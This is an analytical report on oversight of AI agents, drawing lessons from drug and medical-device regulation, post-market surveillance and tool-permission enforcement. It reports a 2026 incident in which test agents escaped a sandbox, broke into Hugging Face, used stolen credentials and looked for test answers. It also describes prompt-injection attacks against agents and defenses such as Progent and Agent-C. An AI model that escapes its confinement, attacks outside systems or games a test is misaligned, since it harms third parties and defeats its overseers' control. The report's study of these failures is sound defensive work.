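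People still disagree about how early anyone could have known that rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks. *Risk of Cardiovascular Events and Rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) pooled the trials one by one in the order they finished. By the end of 2000, patients on rofecoxib had 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3), and the paper concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. Merck objected that most of the weight came from VIGOR, which compared rofecoxib with naproxen, so the result still depended on whether naproxen protects the heart. An analysis that Merck paid for, by Konstam and colleagues (2001), had found no extra risk compared with a placebo.

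Ross, Madigan and colleagues (2009) avoided the naproxen problem by pooling only Merck's placebo-controlled trials. They found a 35% higher risk of clotting events or death by June 2001, with borderline statistical significance, and a clearer result by April 2002. Some of them had worked as consultants for people suing Merck. Still, their analysis suggests that it would have been reasonable to act in 2001 or early 2002, between Jüni's date and Merck's. Merck had much of the data needed, but outsiders couldn't pool the trials because they hadn't seen them. Most of the delay came between having a signal and acting on it, and more voluntary reports would not have shortened it.

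### Surveillance that counts everyone

Registries of hip replacements have a better record. DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, sold a metal-on-metal hip called the ASR, one version of which entered the United States through 510(k) clearance. *Out of Joint* (Cohen, 2011) reports that Australia's national registry found in 2007 that the ASR needed replacing unusually often. DePuy stopped selling it in Australia in late 2009. By August 2010, about 93,000 people had received an ASR. DePuy recalled it worldwide that month, after the registry for England and Wales found that about one in eight patients had needed a second operation within five years.

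The registries worked because surgeons recorded nearly every operation and the exact model of implant, which let analysts compare the ASR's failure rate with those of dozens of other hips. The outcome, a second operation, was also hard to miss or dispute because it goes into the same registry as the first. But the worldwide recall came about three years after the first signal, and surgeons kept implanting the hip in the meantime.

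FDA's Sentinel system does something similar for drugs using insurance claims and health records. Congress told the agency to build it in 2007, partly because of rofecoxib. Its pilot proved useful when dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in October 2010, drew many reports of serious bleeding. Southworth, Reichman and Unger (2013), who worked at FDA, used the pilot to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, the old standard. Bleeding in the gut happened 1.6 times per 100,000 days on dabigatran and 3.5 times on warfarin. Doctors had probably stopped reporting bleeding on warfarin because the risk was already well known.

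That comparison didn't adjust for patients' age or illness. A later FDA study of older patients did, and it found fewer bleeds in the brain with dabigatran but somewhat more in the gut. So Sentinel quickly corrected a false alarm, but its first answer was partly wrong. Devices are harder to follow this way because insurance claims often don't record which model a patient received.

Like a registry, a complete log of an agent's tool calls would cover every task. To be as useful as a registry, it would also need the exact version of the agent and some record of what happened afterwards. Companies can easily record the version, but the log often lacks the outcome. For example, it may show that the agent issued a refund when only warehouse staff know that the returned box was empty.

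### An agent with a million tasks a day

Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks a day and makes a serious mistake in one of every 100,000, a rate that even 300,000 test runs without a mistake would barely rule out. It makes about ten such mistakes a day. If people report 6% of them, as with drug reactions, the maker receives an average of 0.6 reports a day. If someone needs ten reports to see a pattern, they will see it after about 17 days, when the agent has made about 167 serious mistakes.

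In general, if the agent does *N* tasks a day with failure rate *p*, people report a share *r* of the failures, and an analyst needs *k* reports, then

days until detection = *k* / (*N* × *p* × *r*)

failures by then = *k* / *r*.

The second formula doesn't contain *N* or *p*. Its result depends on how many reports the analyst needs and what share of failures people report. A busier agent reaches its 167th failure sooner, but the maker also finds out sooner. If the maker then takes *d* days to act, another *N* × *p* × *d* failures occur, and this number is larger for a busier agent. The table assumes a two-week delay.

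| Share of failures the maker learns about | Days until the tenth | Failures by then | Failures if the maker takes 14 more days to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 17 | 167 | 307 |
| 50% | 2 | 20 | 160 |
| 100% | 1 | 10 | 150 |

Better reporting removes most of the failures that occur before detection, but nearly all that remain come from the delay in acting. The cases of rofecoxib and the ASR hip suggest that this delay can be far longer than two weeks.

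The calculation also assumes that all the reports reach one person. If a thousand shops share those million tasks equally, each sees one failure every 100 days and will probably treat it as a fluke. Somebody has to pool the reports. The maker is the obvious candidate, but it may not want to publicise a pattern it finds.

Complete logs could cut detection time to about a day, provided someone knows what to look for. If the agent breaks a declared limit, a program can spot the first violation. If every call is within the rules, as in the empty-box fraud, the failures are in the log but look like ordinary refunds. Once somebody in the warehouse works out the trick, the shop can search its old logs and find every previous case that afternoon. Doctors couldn't pick out the heart attacks that rofecoxib caused in the same way, because no record shows which patients would have had one anyway.

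Surveillance after release helps little if the harm is irreversible, and some failures might be so bad that even one is unacceptable. Monitoring would have to stop those failures between the agent's first wrong step and its last, which may leave little time because agents work fast.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the AI hosting company. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how well its models could hack, and had confined them to an environment meant to have no direct internet access. The agents got out and looked for the answers to the test. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, gives the dates of the attack and the disclosures. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds what happened inside OpenAI, based on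 a talk the company gave in August.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI gets in touch to ask whether it has been affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies what its agents did inside its own network and begins cancelling stolen credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, learns that it already has because the attacker used them, and realises that the attacker was its own agents |
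| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 27–28 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline, and OpenAI adds that the agents also got into four accounts on other services |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several signals. Hugging Face then used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken people days. It also called in outside specialists and reported the attack to the police. So detection took days rather than the years it took with rofecoxib, mostly because Hugging Face had complete logs and was looking for intruders.

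OpenAI (2026) says its own security team also discovered the activity, but gives no date. By Willison's account, OpenAI realised it was responsible a week after the attack ended. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted at the time that OpenAI hadn't said how long the agents had access before anyone detected them.

Attribution was the step that failed for longest. Hugging Face could see everything the attacker did on its systems, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI could have known, because it ran the agents and had set a limit that they had plainly exceeded. A declared limit and a log aren't enough if the maker doesn't compare them promptly. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

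OpenAI investigated with help from CrowdStrike, a security company, and invited two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. According to METR's report, reposted by beSpacific (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July. Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. An air-crash investigator would ask those questions first. METR's findings about the agents are valuable, but they don't show how well OpenAI itself performed. California's attorney general, who can ask about that without the company's permission, later announced an investigation too.

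### What has reached governments

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to the office that receives the reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

Only the law's fourth kind of reportable incident, in which a model deceives its developer, could have applied. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, think that the agents may have used deception but that the hardest condition to show would be a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly because OpenAI had designed the test to measure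 hacking, not to see whether its models would attack a real company.

Their best objection is that the law requires a company to report an incident only if it shows deception and increased risk, but often nobody can establish either without the investigation that the report is supposed to start.

The public can't tell how many reports California has received. The reports are exempt from public records requests, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. The first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

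Companies must report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, but the AI Act doesn't say clearly how serious an incident has to be. Hennis (2026) describes one report that OpenAI filed in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a separate incident, known as RubyGems, but that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that similar incidents in future may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that by October the AI Office was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic, while lawyers disputed whether the Act covered what had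 happened.

Most of what the public knows has therefore come from companies that volunteered it. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, according to CBS News, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed some of their own. Other developers may have had no incidents, or may not have disclosed them. Arnold and Llerena point out that voluntary disclosure brings extra scrutiny to the most open companies, which gives the rest a reason not to disclose.

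According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, likewise concludes that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Medical device law offers a simple model for widening the duty to report. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt this time. About 65% of the 4.4 million reports that Everhart and colleagues studied were of malfunctions. The break-in at Hugging Face was a similar event, a serious failure with no known injuries. A law for agents could require a report whenever an agent gets past a limit its maker has set, without anyone having to prove deception or predict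 a catastrophe first. The law would need a threshold for agents as busy as the one with a million tasks a day, or regulators would receive millions of reports that they don't have the staff to read.

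## What a premarket requirement costs

A premarket requirement makes companies pay for tests and applications, and it delays everyone's access to the product. It may also discourage companies from inventing new products. The money is the easiest of these effects to measure. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey of 204 mostly young device companies, which reported average FDA-related costs of $24 million for 510(k) clearance and $75 million for premarket approval. The companies had an obvious reason to give high figures. Lost inventions are much harder to measure because there is no record of products that were never invented.

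### Drugs after 1962 and 1992

In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman examined the effects of the 1962 law that made companies prove a drug worked before selling it. According to his table, which Stanford University course notes reproduce, companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, but 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Other new drugs, such as new combinations of old ingredients, fell from 298 a year to 94. Peltzman concluded that the law had left consumers worse off.

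The law may not have caused the whole fall. Thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors as well as Congress, and researchers may have been running out of easy discoveries. Economists later used Britain as a comparison, since its drug companies faced similar scientific problems without the 1962 law. Research productivity fell there too, but by less, which suggests the law caused part of the American fall. The count also includes every missing drug as a loss, although Congress passed the law to keep out drugs that don't work.

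In 1992 Congress let FDA charge companies fees to fund faster drug reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained more from the earlier access than they lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. But the fees sped up FDA's decisions and left the required trials in place, so the estimate covers the effect of shorter reviews and not the effect of requiring less testing.

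The value of faster approval depends on what people can use in the meantime. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that accelerated approval of the Covid vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits, because there was no good substitute and the whole economy depended on them. Delaying the tenth similar painkiller by a month would do little harm. People who are waiting may also turn to a worse, unregulated alternative. For example, a shop that can't yet use a certified refund agent might give an ordinary chatbot the password to its payment account.

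### The first device of its kind

Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first high-risk device of a new type spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the next one. Stern roughly estimates that this delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing the first device to market.

Approval times had little to do with how novel a device's technology was. Much of the delay seems to come from uncertainty about what the FDA will want to see. *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, Smith School of Business's summary of the research, reports that the delay makes small companies less likely to be first with a new kind of device, and that timely guidance from the regulator would reduce the uncertainty. Before the first application arrives, a certifier of agents could publish its tests for, say, agents that move money, without lowering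 its standards.

### Moving devices to lighter rules

FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device into a lower risk class, which lets researchers study the effect of removing a requirement. Rogers compared the types FDA moved with similar types it did not move, before and after each change. FDA moved twelve types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, so their makers could use 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval. Another 56 went from Class II to Class I, where makers generally only have to register their factory.

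| Change after the move | Class III to II | Class II to I |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patents | At least 140% more | 62% more, but not statistically clear in the preferred comparison |
| Companies entering for the first time | 600% more, by FDA submissions | 72% more, by patents |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Serious adverse events | No clear change, though hospitalisations may have risen | Hospitalisations 61–71% lower |

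Some of the percentage increases start from very small numbers. Before the move to Class II, a typical type of device attracted one new company every ten years, so a 600% increase means about seven in the same period. Still, the direction is clear, and it fits Stern's finding about small companies. Submissions rose by roughly 850% among the companies with the least experience of FDA review and by about 50% among those with the most.

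Rogers attributes the surprising fall in injuries to liability. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave many companies a defence in court, and they lost it when their devices moved to Class I. Safety improved mostly among large companies, which can't easily escape a judgment by going bankrupt. In a later round of moves in 2015, the companies had no such defence to lose, and safety didn't improve. If Rogers is right, the study shows what happens when regulators relax review and courts become stricter at the same time. A law that relaxed review and also protected companies from lawsuits might well increase injuries.

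Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, questioned the injury figures in an earlier draft of that paper. FDA's adverse event database added manufacturers' reports only in 1996, not long before many devices moved to Class I, so the years before the move may be a poor guide to what would have happened without it. Rogers has since divided the injuries by the number of procedures where possible, with similar results, but that doesn't fully answer the objection. Fiedler also doubted that the Class III results apply to other devices in that class, because FDA chose types unusually suited to lighter rules.

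The age of the device type also mattered. Rogers estimates that moving a type from Class III to Class II no longer makes its devices more dangerous once the type is about 30 years old, and that the same is true of a move to Class I at about 63 years. By then, engineers know how the device fails. Agents are much younger than that, but a maker that logs a million tasks a day could learn about their failures much faster than surgeons learned about implant failures.

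### What more testing is worth

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) quantifies the benefits and drawbacks of stricter premarket testing, using data from 2004 to 2013 on coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open the arteries of the heart. In the United States, makers had to show that a stent was effective, often in a large randomised trial, while in Europe a smaller trial was usually enough. As a result, European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe 10 months earlier. But only 20% of stents in Europe had a published trial before they went on sale there, compared with 86% in the United States, and the typical trial evidence covered 280 patients in Europe and 1,313 in the United States.

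Grennan and Town then compared stents on sale in Europe that were going through American trials with those that weren't. Doctors seemed equally unsure about both groups at first. Over the next two years, they used stents from the trial group more, and those stents' market shares settled down, as one would expect if doctors were learning which were good. Neither happened with the other group. One stent, CoStar, looked promising in small studies, but its European sales collapsed when the large American trial showed that it was worse than its rivals. As a check, Grennan and Town examined the balloons that doctors use to widen arteries, for which Europe and America had similar rules, and found no such pattern.

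To turn this into a value, they built a model in which a doctor values a stent by its expected quality, minus a penalty for uncertainty and a small one for price:

value = expected quality − (*ρ*/2) × *σ*² − price penalty

Here *σ* is the doctor's uncertainty about the stent's quality and *ρ* measures dislike of risk. With Grennan and Town's estimates, after *T* months of trials beyond the European minimum,

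1/*σ*² ≈ 29 + 1.6 × *T*.

The first year of extra trials reduces the uncertainty *σ* from 0.19 to 0.14, but the second reduces it only to 0.12. Each month of trials also delays the stent by a month and costs the maker $1.6 million, so at some point the reduction in uncertainty no longer justifies another month.

Grennan and Town assume that makers know no more than doctors once the European tests are done, which is plausible for stents because specialists follow the trials closely. They also assume that prices don't change. They couldn't predict which companies would drop out if trials got longer, so they calculated two extremes, one in which companies enter as if the trials were free and another in which they stay out unless their expected profits cover the cost. The ranges in the table come from those two cases. "Total surplus" means the benefit to patients plus the companies' profits,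 minus the cost of the trials.

| Assumption | Best length of extra trials | Gain in total surplus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 16–17 months | 3.9–6.3% |
| Europe keeps learning from American trials | 6–13 months | 1.0–2.7% |
| Trials cost five times as much | 0–17 months | 0–6.3% |
| New stents vary half as much in quality | 0–1 month | 0–0.1% |
| No stents already on sale | 7–8 months | 3.7–5.4% |
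| Trials teach doctors five times as fast | 9–11 months | 12.6–14.5% |

The American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy, while the European rules required too little testing. Testing also enlarged the market. The model predicts that without any testing, doctors wouldn't trust the product and would implant a stent in 12.5% of the patients they examined for one, compared with 24% under the European rules. These results are almost the opposite of Peltzman's conclusion, though they concern a different product and period.

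The last row of the table matters most for agents. A maker can run thousands of simulated refunds overnight, so people can learn about an agent from tests much faster than they learn about a stent from a trial. In the model, faster learning makes testing more valuable but also shortens the optimal testing period. This supports requiring a lot of evidence from agent makers, but not a long wait before deployment.

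Grennan and Town also estimated the value of better surveillance. In their data, doctors learned nothing measurable from ordinary use, because nobody systematically linked each stent to what happened to the patient. If doctors could learn as much from surveillance as from trials, at no extra cost, no trials beyond the European minimum would be worthwhile, and total surplus would be 15–18% higher than under the best policy based on premarket trials alone. This is an upper limit, because surveillance costs money and lacks a randomised control group.

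Both regions already required basic safety tests, so the study can't measure the value of those tests. It also doesn't count stents that nobody tried to invent because the trials were too expensive, which was Peltzman's main concern. Grennan and Town warn against applying their numbers to other products without care because, as the table shows, more testing is no longer justified if new products vary only half as much in quality.

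### Speeding up review for promising devices

FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program offers faster and more flexible review for devices that promise more effective treatment of serious conditions. This can include changes to the clinical trials FDA expects. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* found that 17 of the 160 breakthrough devices authorised by mid-2025 had been recalled, one in Class I and 16 in Class II.

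That is 10.6%, almost exactly the rate that Dubin and colleagues found among all devices cleared through 510(k). Without a comparison group of similar devices that had ordinary review, the figure can't show whether faster review did harm. Many of the breakthrough devices had been on sale for only a year or two, so more recalls will probably follow. But the devices are meant for seriously ill people, and some would have had recalls after any review. The Stanford analysis cites earlier research in which high-risk devices with priority review had more and earlier recalls than those with standard review.

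More than half of the breakthrough devices authorised in 2024 went through 510(k) clearance, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to an existing one. That requirement seems hard to reconcile with being a breakthrough, and FDA rarely publishes its reasons for granting the label. Any expedited review for AI agents would attract similarly questionable applications.

The analysis also describes a problem that fits Rogers's results. Premarket approval shields a device maker from many lawsuits in state courts, apparently even if the review was expedited. Patients then bear more of the risk of a new device, while its maker benefits from the quick decision.

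### When approval beats liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) uses a mathematical model to compare approval, later withdrawal and liability. In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Before release, the company pays for tests and everyone sees the results. After release, use provides more information for free, but a bad product does harm in the meantime. The ideal policy has three thresholds for the probability that the product is good. The company should abandon the product if the probability falls below the lowest threshold, release it if the probability rises above the highest, and withdraw a released product if the probability falls below the middle one.

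Without intervention, the company would release the product at once and never withdraw it, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. Liability changes this by charging the company for each day that a bad product is on sale. The right charge depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to other people. If the company captures all the benefit, it should pay for all the harm, which will lead it to make every decision correctly.

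Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good agent is worth $10,000 a day to society, of which its maker earns $5,000. A bad agent costs society $20,000 a day and also earns its maker $5,000. Full liability would charge the maker $25,000 a day for a bad agent, leaving it with the whole $20,000 loss. Because it gets only half of the gain from a good agent, it would abandon promising agents too soon. With a charge of $15,000, the maker would lose $10,000 a day on a bad agent and gain $5,000 on a good one. That is the same two-to-one ratio as society's, so the maker would withdraw agents when society would want it to. But it would pay the full cost of tests and get only half of their benefit to society, so it would test too little and release too early.

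In Henry and colleagues' model, liability works better than approval when people other than the company get little of the benefit, and approval works better when they get a lot. If the benefit to others is large enough, as with a vaccine, the regulator should drop liability and set a fairly lenient standard for approval, so that companies keep testing. If the benefit is smaller, the regulator should combine approval, withdrawal and liability. The power to order withdrawals can't do better on its own than approval does, because the regulator that approves products can also withdraw them.

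The refund agent looks like a case for liability, since its maker and the shop get most of the benefit. But Henry and colleagues assume that the company can pay, and a maker with almost no assets would ignore the charge, as in Shavell's analysis. They also assume that the regulator serves the public, and they don't count the cost of running it.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) give a different reason for testing AI systems before release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that a tax matched to the harm fails because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each one believes. In their model of AI regulation, the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

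The cost of reversing a decision also matters. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies cases where information arrives only after an activity has begun and undoing the activity is expensive. A shop can easily disconnect a refund agent in its second week, but disconnecting it after a year may be expensive because the shop has dismissed the people who used to handle refunds.

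### A simple test

A rough calculation shows when a review is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that a product has a serious fault, *r* the share of such faults that review catches, and *L* the loss the fault would cause before someone withdrew the product. If review takes *D* days, each day of delay costs *k*, and tests and fees cost *F*, review pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *D* × *k* + *F*.

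The numbers in this example are invented. A product has a 2% chance of a serious fault, review catches half of such faults, and an uncaught fault would cost $50 million before the product is withdrawn. On average, review saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $50 million, or $0.5 million. If it takes 60 days and each day costs $20,000, the delay alone costs $1.2 million, so the review isn't worth having. If the fault would cost $500 million, the same review saves $5 million and is clearly worthwhile. Counting only the cost of delay, the review breaks even when an uncaught fault would cost $120 million.

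Cutting the review to five days reduces the cost of delay to $100,000, which makes the review worthwhile for any loss above $10 million. But if monitoring logs let the maker withdraw the product in half the time, *L* might fall by half, and fewer products would need a review.

The daily cost *k* should be the loss to everyone, including customers, not just the maker's lost sales. For an update, *k* is only the value the new version would add over the old one, because the shop can keep using the old one while it waits. *k* can therefore be quite small, unless the update fixes a security hole.

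### Which agents could justify the wait

Drug companies can sell the same molecule for decades, but agents change every time their makers switch to a new model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If each switch needed a 60-day review, the maker of a refund agent would get permission to use the first model at about the time the second came out. A five-day review would take about 8% of the roughly two months between releases. A change control plan that covered model switches would avoid most of these waits.

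Most of the cost of a premarket requirement for AI agents might come from the tests rather than the regulator's decision, as in Carpenter and Ezell's account of drugs. Writing the first good set of tests might take months, but a maker can rerun it on each new model at little cost. Stern's results suggest that the first maker of a new kind of agent would bear most of the cost of developing the tests and later makers would copy them, unless the regulator published the tests.

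The fixed cost of a certificate falls hardest on small builders, so the capture objection is partly right. A small firm that had to certify its own agent would probably buy an agent from a large maker instead. Certifying standard tools, such as a payment service that enforces a refund limit, would let small builders share the cost.

The next table applies the test to four deployments. It keeps the 2% chance of a fault and assumes that review catches half of faults. All the figures are invented, and they exclude fees.

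| Agent | Cost of delay | Loss before someone stops it | Expected saving | Worth reviewing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund agent at one shop, with a cap on refunds | 10 days at $500 = $5,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 | No |
| Coding agent confined to a test system | 30 days at $5,000 = $150,000 | $1 million | $10,000 | No |
| Agent that pays a company's suppliers | 10 days at $2,000 = $20,000 | $5 million | $50,000 | Yes |
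| Agent with access to customer data at 10,000 shops | 30 days at $50,000 = $1.5 million | $400 million | $4 million | Yes |

The refund agent fails the test because its cap keeps the possible loss small. It could pass if the cap were removed or if it were allowed to change bank details. The number of copies matters as much as the permissions, because one fault in an agent that 10,000 shops use can hurt all of them in the same week.

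The least well-supported estimate is the share of faults that review catches, which none of the medical studies could measure. If review catches 10% of faults instead of half, the expected savings fall to $10,000 for the supplier agent and $800,000 for the customer-data agent, less than the cost of the delay in both cases. A regulator could estimate this share better by planting known faults in a few agents and counting how many its certifiers find.

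## Whether an agent's permitted actions can be specified and enforced

Suppose the shop gives its refund agent three tools. The tool read_order looks up an order, issue_refund sends money back, and send_email writes to a customer. The agent may read only orders that belong to the customer it is talking to, refund at most $50 at a time, and send email only to the address on that customer's file. Each tool also accepts only certain types of input. For example, a refund amount must be a number, so issue_refund rejects text before any rule is applied.

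The model can't move money itself. It writes out the call it wants to make, and a separate program compares the call with the shop's rules. If the call passes, the program sends it to the payment service, using a password the model never sees. Otherwise the program returns an error and the model can try something else. Suppose a customer asks about order 17, which cost $40:

| Call the model proposes | What the program finds | Result |
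| --- | --- | --- |
| read_order, order 17 | The order is this customer's | Allowed |
| issue_refund, order 17, $40 | The amount is under $50 | Allowed |
| issue_refund, order 17, $4,000 | The amount is over $50 | Blocked |
| read_order, order 18 | The order is someone else's | Blocked |
| send_email, to a stranger | The address is not on file | Blocked |
| issue_refund, order 17, $40 again | The amount is under $50 | Allowed |

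The last row shows a gap in the rules. The customer has received $80 for a $40 order because the program checked each call separately.

It matters a great deal that the check happens outside the model. If the shop only wrote "never refund more than $50" into the model's instructions, a customer might persuade the model to break the rule. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) makes this point about instructions such as "always ask before deleting", which a model can ignore. The checking program doesn't read the conversation, so nothing a customer writes there can change its rules. It does need the customer's identity, which must come from the shop's login system. If the model supplied the identity, a customer who fooled the model could read anybody's orders.

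### A hundred small refunds

These rules would also allow a hundred separate refunds of $50, a loss of $5,000. The shop can't prevent this by listing the bad sequences, because there are far too many of them. But a rule about the agent's history needs only a short summary of that history. To cap daily refunds, the program keeps a running total and allows a refund only if

total so far today + new refund ≤ daily limit.

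That one number is enough to apply the cap to every possible sequence. A similar total for each order would stop the double refund.

A cap also limits the damage from tricks that nobody anticipated. If the daily limit is $500 and the shop takes two weeks to notice a fraud, it loses at most $7,000 in refunds.

The shop has to total refunds across every conversation and every copy of the agent. Muruaga's design tracks what an agent has done during a session and assumes that an attacker can't operate across sessions, but a refund cheat can easily open a hundred chats and ask for $50 in each.

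Other rules concern combinations of actions. An agent that may read confidential documents and may send email to outsiders can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. Muruaga therefore lets an organisation ban combinations, and the software blocks the call that would complete one. The refund agent needs to read orders and send emails, so the shop can't ban that pair and has to restrict who receives the emails, as the third of its original limits does.

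### Proposal, certification, execution

A more general approach is to check whole sequences before they run. Liu, Wang and Capponi (2026), in *No Certificate, No Execution*, call theirs Proposal–Certification–Execution. A model proposes a sequence of actions, together with the evidence and approvals that support it. A separate certifier compares the proposal with a policy and either issues a certificate, rejects the proposal or passes it to a person or a stronger certifier. An executor then carries out only what has a certificate. (This kind of certificate covers one run of the agent and can come from a program. It is not an outsider's approval of the agent before release.)

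Liu and colleagues prove with an example that checking single actions isn't enough. In their example, a policy allows an employee to query a protected database up to five times within a set period. Six queries in that period break the policy, even though each one is permitted on its own.

Their main theorem is that every sequence the system carries out will comply with the policy. It rests on three assumptions:

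- The certifier never approves a sequence that breaks the policy.
- The executor acts only on certified sequences.
- What the executor does matches what the certifier approved, or the system stops before doing anything irreversible.

The proof takes only a few lines because these assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. Building a system that satisfies them is much harder. The theorem also doesn't show that the policy is good, and Liu and colleagues say that harmful behaviour can still be certified if the policy is harmful or incomplete.

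They also give a formula that a regulator could use to measure an imperfect certifier. Let *g* be the share of proposed sequences that break the policy, *m* the share that comply but fail to get a certificate, and *u* the share that break the policy and get a certificate anyway. The share that runs is

*y* = 1 − *g* − *m* + *u*.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 sequences, of which 100 break the policy. The certifier rejects 150 sequences that comply and approves 10 that don't. Of the 760 sequences that then run, 10 (1.3%) break the policy. A certifier could reduce *u* to zero by rejecting everything, so a regulator would need to ask about *m* as well.

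The refund agent can't propose a whole conversation in advance, because it doesn't know what the customer will say. For long tasks, Liu and colleagues let the certifier check the sequence so far before each irreversible step. For the refund agent, this check comes close to the running totals described above, with more evidence attached to each refund. Liu and colleagues report no experiments.

### Four ways to build the check

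Several groups have built working systems, which differ mainly in where the rules come from. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use rules about tool names and their inputs, and block any call that no rule allows. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. It goes like this:

1. A language model turns the request into a rule that allows only a search for that email.
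2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The language model proposes new rules that allow the tools for this.
3. A solver, which is a program that settles questions of logic, works out whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones didn't. They do, so they need approval.
4. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the language model limits posts to that name. This only narrows the rules, so it takes effect automatically.
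5. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent will read. Progent assumes that the user is honest and that only this material might contain hostile instructions. At the refund shop, however, the customer gives the instructions and may be dishonest. The shop would have to rely on fixed rules, which Progent also supports and which rules written for a particular task can't override.

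*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a system called Agent-C on almost this problem. Its rules can refer to earlier tool calls and to the shop's records, so a developer can require the agent to identify a customer before opening an order. Another rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a PayPal refund. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal, even though the rule was in its instructions. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the customer to a person.

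Even that rule is harder to translate into code than it looks. The version printed in the paper accepts the original payment method or any payment name that contains "gift_card", but doesn't check that the gift card belongs to the customer. The payment tool may well check that, but a certifier would need to confirm it.

In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe software that turns a user's current request into a short-lived certificate listing the kinds of action, the records and the effects that the request justifies. If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the software hides the tool that exports records in bulk. It then compares each proposed tool call with the certificate, and turns riskier actions into drafts for a person to review. The certificate can only reduce the agent's existing permissions.

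A2AS (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) is the design most like a filed declaration. A developer writes a file called a behaviour certificate, which lists the tools, files and commands the agent may use. The software loads this file with the agent and enforces it while the agent runs. An organisation may sign its own certificate after inspecting the agent, so a certificate doesn't imply outside review. Neelou and colleagues give no test results, and warn that a badly configured certificate can create a false sense of security.

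### How well the checks work

AgentDojo and ASB, in the table below, are public collections of tasks and prompt injection attacks for testing agents.

| Design and test | Attacks or rule-breaking | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progent on AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent on ASB | Successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | About the same |
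| Agent-C with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Compliance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% | Rose from 71.8% to 75.2% |
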